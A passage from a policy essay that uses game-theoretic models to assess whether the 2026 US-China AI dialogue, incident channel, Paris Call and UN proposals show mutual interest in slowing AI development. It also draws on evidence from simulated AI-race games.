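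The official response came mostly from regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, according to a CBS News report in October. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of the same two companies. Both bodies treated the incidents as company failures that a regulator could correct. That is consistent with a moderate fear of accidents, and a government could respond this way without thinking that the race itself is the problem.

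Before the September summit, Washington proposed to Beijing an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). American officials therefore seem to think that some AI accidents could hurt both countries, but the proposal does not show whether they fear such accidents enough to slow down AI development.

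Roussel and colleagues are probably right that perceived harm has risen since 2023, but the evidence is much stronger for experts and the public than for heads of government. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a rise in perceived harm does not make a pause more likely if the perceived value of winning rises just as fast, and Trump's remark about winning suggests that this value may be rising too.

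### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to a game of Harmony, because neither government appeared to want a machine to make that decision, so each could make the promise without giving up anything it valued.

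The 2026 AI talks between the United States and China began as part of a trade negotiation. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chinese state television reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue in New York (央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

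Putting AI on a trade agenda lets negotiators make up for an unequal AI deal with concessions on tariffs or farm purchases, which is harder when AI is the only subject. But a quarrel over trade could then interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

Expectations for the summit were low. PBS News noted in the headline of *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) that each country saw the other as the problem. On September 24, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)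 presented the two leaders as at odds over safeguards. Xi also said that the countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate (Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties*, 2026).

These positions are closer than they sound. A country can keep AI under human control while developing it as fast as possible, and Xi's reported remarks didn't include a proposal to slow down. Trump may therefore have been right that neither side was asking for new limits.

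The White House published the results late on September 25, and the Chinese State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
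| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Second measure | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI, as does *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua. This makes no practical difference, but it shows that two governments can publish different accounts of even a very short agreement. A treaty that limited what each could build would have to be much more precise.

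Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

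American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

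### Whether the November exchange took place

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). As of November 17, the talks had not yet taken place, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

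Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence, that both were strongly interested in it, and that they thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. He also said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance. On the same day he said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology.

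In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and repeats that AI must remain under human control. The article doesn't mention guardrails or attribute any remark about AI to Trump. It says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but not whether the plan will include AI.

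Neither Xinhua's account nor Trump's reported remarks mention a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November happened. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. The governments could settle the question with a brief public statement. Without one, the dialogue is a weak signal so far, because a state can't gain a reputation for keeping its word if nobody can tell whether it did.

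*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. George Chen, a consultant quoted there, thought the two sides might prefer to build trust by starting with something easy, such as farm trade. Kydd's model suggests that this would build little trust about AI, because a state that planned to exploit its rival later would also be willing to buy farm goods now.

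### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to bring in more countries. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

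Two weeks later António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, made a non-binding appeal for much more. He called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

| | Paris Call | Guterres's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six countries and ten companies | Every country, if they agree |
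| What it asks | Some outside testing and shared alerts | A global framework with independent oversight |
| Deadline | None | One year |
| Main weakness | The two leading AI powers are missing | It needs the consent of governments that oppose it |

The two efforts fit Barrett's finding that agreements tend to be either small or undemanding, and the Paris Call is both. It could still be useful, since its signers include two of the leading American developers and an alert from one of them could warn everyone. But each signer can decide for itself when outside testing is "appropriate", so a company could skip a test without breaking its promise.

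The absence of the United States and China from the Paris Call is more informative than the signatures. Joining would have required very little of them, and both had already accepted a similar alert channel with each other, so the burden of joining is a poor explanation for their absence. The United States may simply dislike multilateral rules, as Kratsios's remarks suggest, and according to Stan it has also asked the Group of 20 not to govern AI. Such a dislike would be a serious obstacle to Guterres's plan, though not to a deal between two countries. China's absence is harder to explain because it has generally favored a role for the United Nations, and in 2025 it proposed a world organization for AI cooperation.

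### Evidence from simulated AI races

No government has yet had to decide whether to stop just short of superintelligence, so some researchers have people act out the decision. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran over four years. Players play leaders in governments and AI companies. They negotiate, choose which technologies to pursue, and may work against one another, while facilitators decide the consequences.

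In the simulation games, races tended to destabilize the world, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, because a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments.

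If the states had been in Deadlock, they would have had no reason to sign agreements. One would expect agreements to form and then weaken in a Prisoner's Dilemma without good enforcement, or in a Stag Hunt where trust is low. Because agreements can weaken in this way, a signed summit text may not change very much.

However, the games are better evidence of how people behave in a race than of which race states are in. The designers and facilitators decide how dangerous unsafe AI is in the game, so a player who becomes cautious after a simulated disaster is responding to their assumptions, whereas a real president would have to judge the danger from disputed evidence. The findings are also the facilitators' impressions of patterns across sessions, with no comparison group that played under different rules. People who choose to spend a day on an AI governance exercise may be more interested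 in cooperation than the average cabinet member, and they don't risk losing an election by giving up the lead.

### Which game fits best

Which model fits best depends on what the agreement would require. For a shared slowdown, the public evidence fits Deadlock best, mainly because of the American position. A government in a Prisoner's Dilemma wants mutual restraint but doubts it can be enforced, so one would expect it to complain about cheating and ask for inspections and penalties. Trump has instead objected to the limits themselves. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and, in September, resisted new guardrails to preserve American leadership. One government with Deadlock preferences is enough to prevent an agreement, so this conclusion doesn't depend on what China wants.

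This conclusion is tentative. Dulles sounded much the same in 1955, when, by Fearon's account, he was holding out for better terms. Trump's language also shifted between September and November, from no change to minimum guardrails. And a leader's preferences can differ from the country's, so two presidents might be in a Deadlock while their nations are in a Stag Hunt, which could become apparent under a new president.

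Sharing warnings about accidents looks much more like a game of Harmony. Each country would benefit from hearing that a rogue model was loose on its networks, and would usually benefit from warning the other. So the two governments could agree on a warning channel within days while agreeing on almost nothing about the pace of development.

A hotline is therefore weak evidence of which game states are in. Suppose that in the RAND model both states are racing, the shared harm of haste is 2, and a hotline would reduce it to 1.5. Each state's payoff would rise from 4 to 4.5, so both would want the hotline whether they were racing out of mistrust or greed. Two states in Deadlock would want it for the same reason.

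The hotline could even make restraint less likely. Accelerating is worth 1.6 in this example. With a harm of 2, the game is a Stag Hunt, in which a state will hold back if it is 80 percent sure that its rival will too. If the hotline reduced the harm to 1.5, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. A hotline could still be worthwhile, because governments might race anyway and a safer race is better. It could also encourage restraint if a series of alarming alerts persuaded the less worried government, whose opinion matters most, that accidents are more likely than it had thought.

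Talks are similarly ambiguous. A state that wants mutual restraint would hold them to build trust, while a state that wants to win might hold them to learn about its rival or to encourage it to slow down. Different behavior would be needed to tell the games apart:

| If a government... | its preferences are probably those of |
|---|---|
| slows down whatever its rival does | Harmony |
| slows down once it can see its rival slowing, and stays slow without penalties | Stag Hunt |
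| accepts limits only with penalties, and cheats where it expects no one to notice | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| slows down only when it is convinced that its rival won't | Chicken |
| refuses a mutual slowdown even with inspections, penalties and a fair share of the gains | Deadlock |

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly faced most of these choices. Racing fits three of the five games, because a state in a Stag Hunt also races when it expects its rival to. To tell these games apart, one government would have to make a specific offer, such as a six-month limit on the largest training runs that would lapse if the other side exceeded it. A state in a Stag Hunt should accept if it can check that the limit is holding. A state in a Prisoner's Dilemma might also accept, but would look for ways around the limit. A refusal would suggest Deadlock only if the government making the offer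 had also tried better terms.

The limit would have to last long enough that both sides had something to lose by waiting. A government with no large training run planned for the next six months could accept a six-month limit without giving anything up, so its rival would learn nothing from the acceptance.
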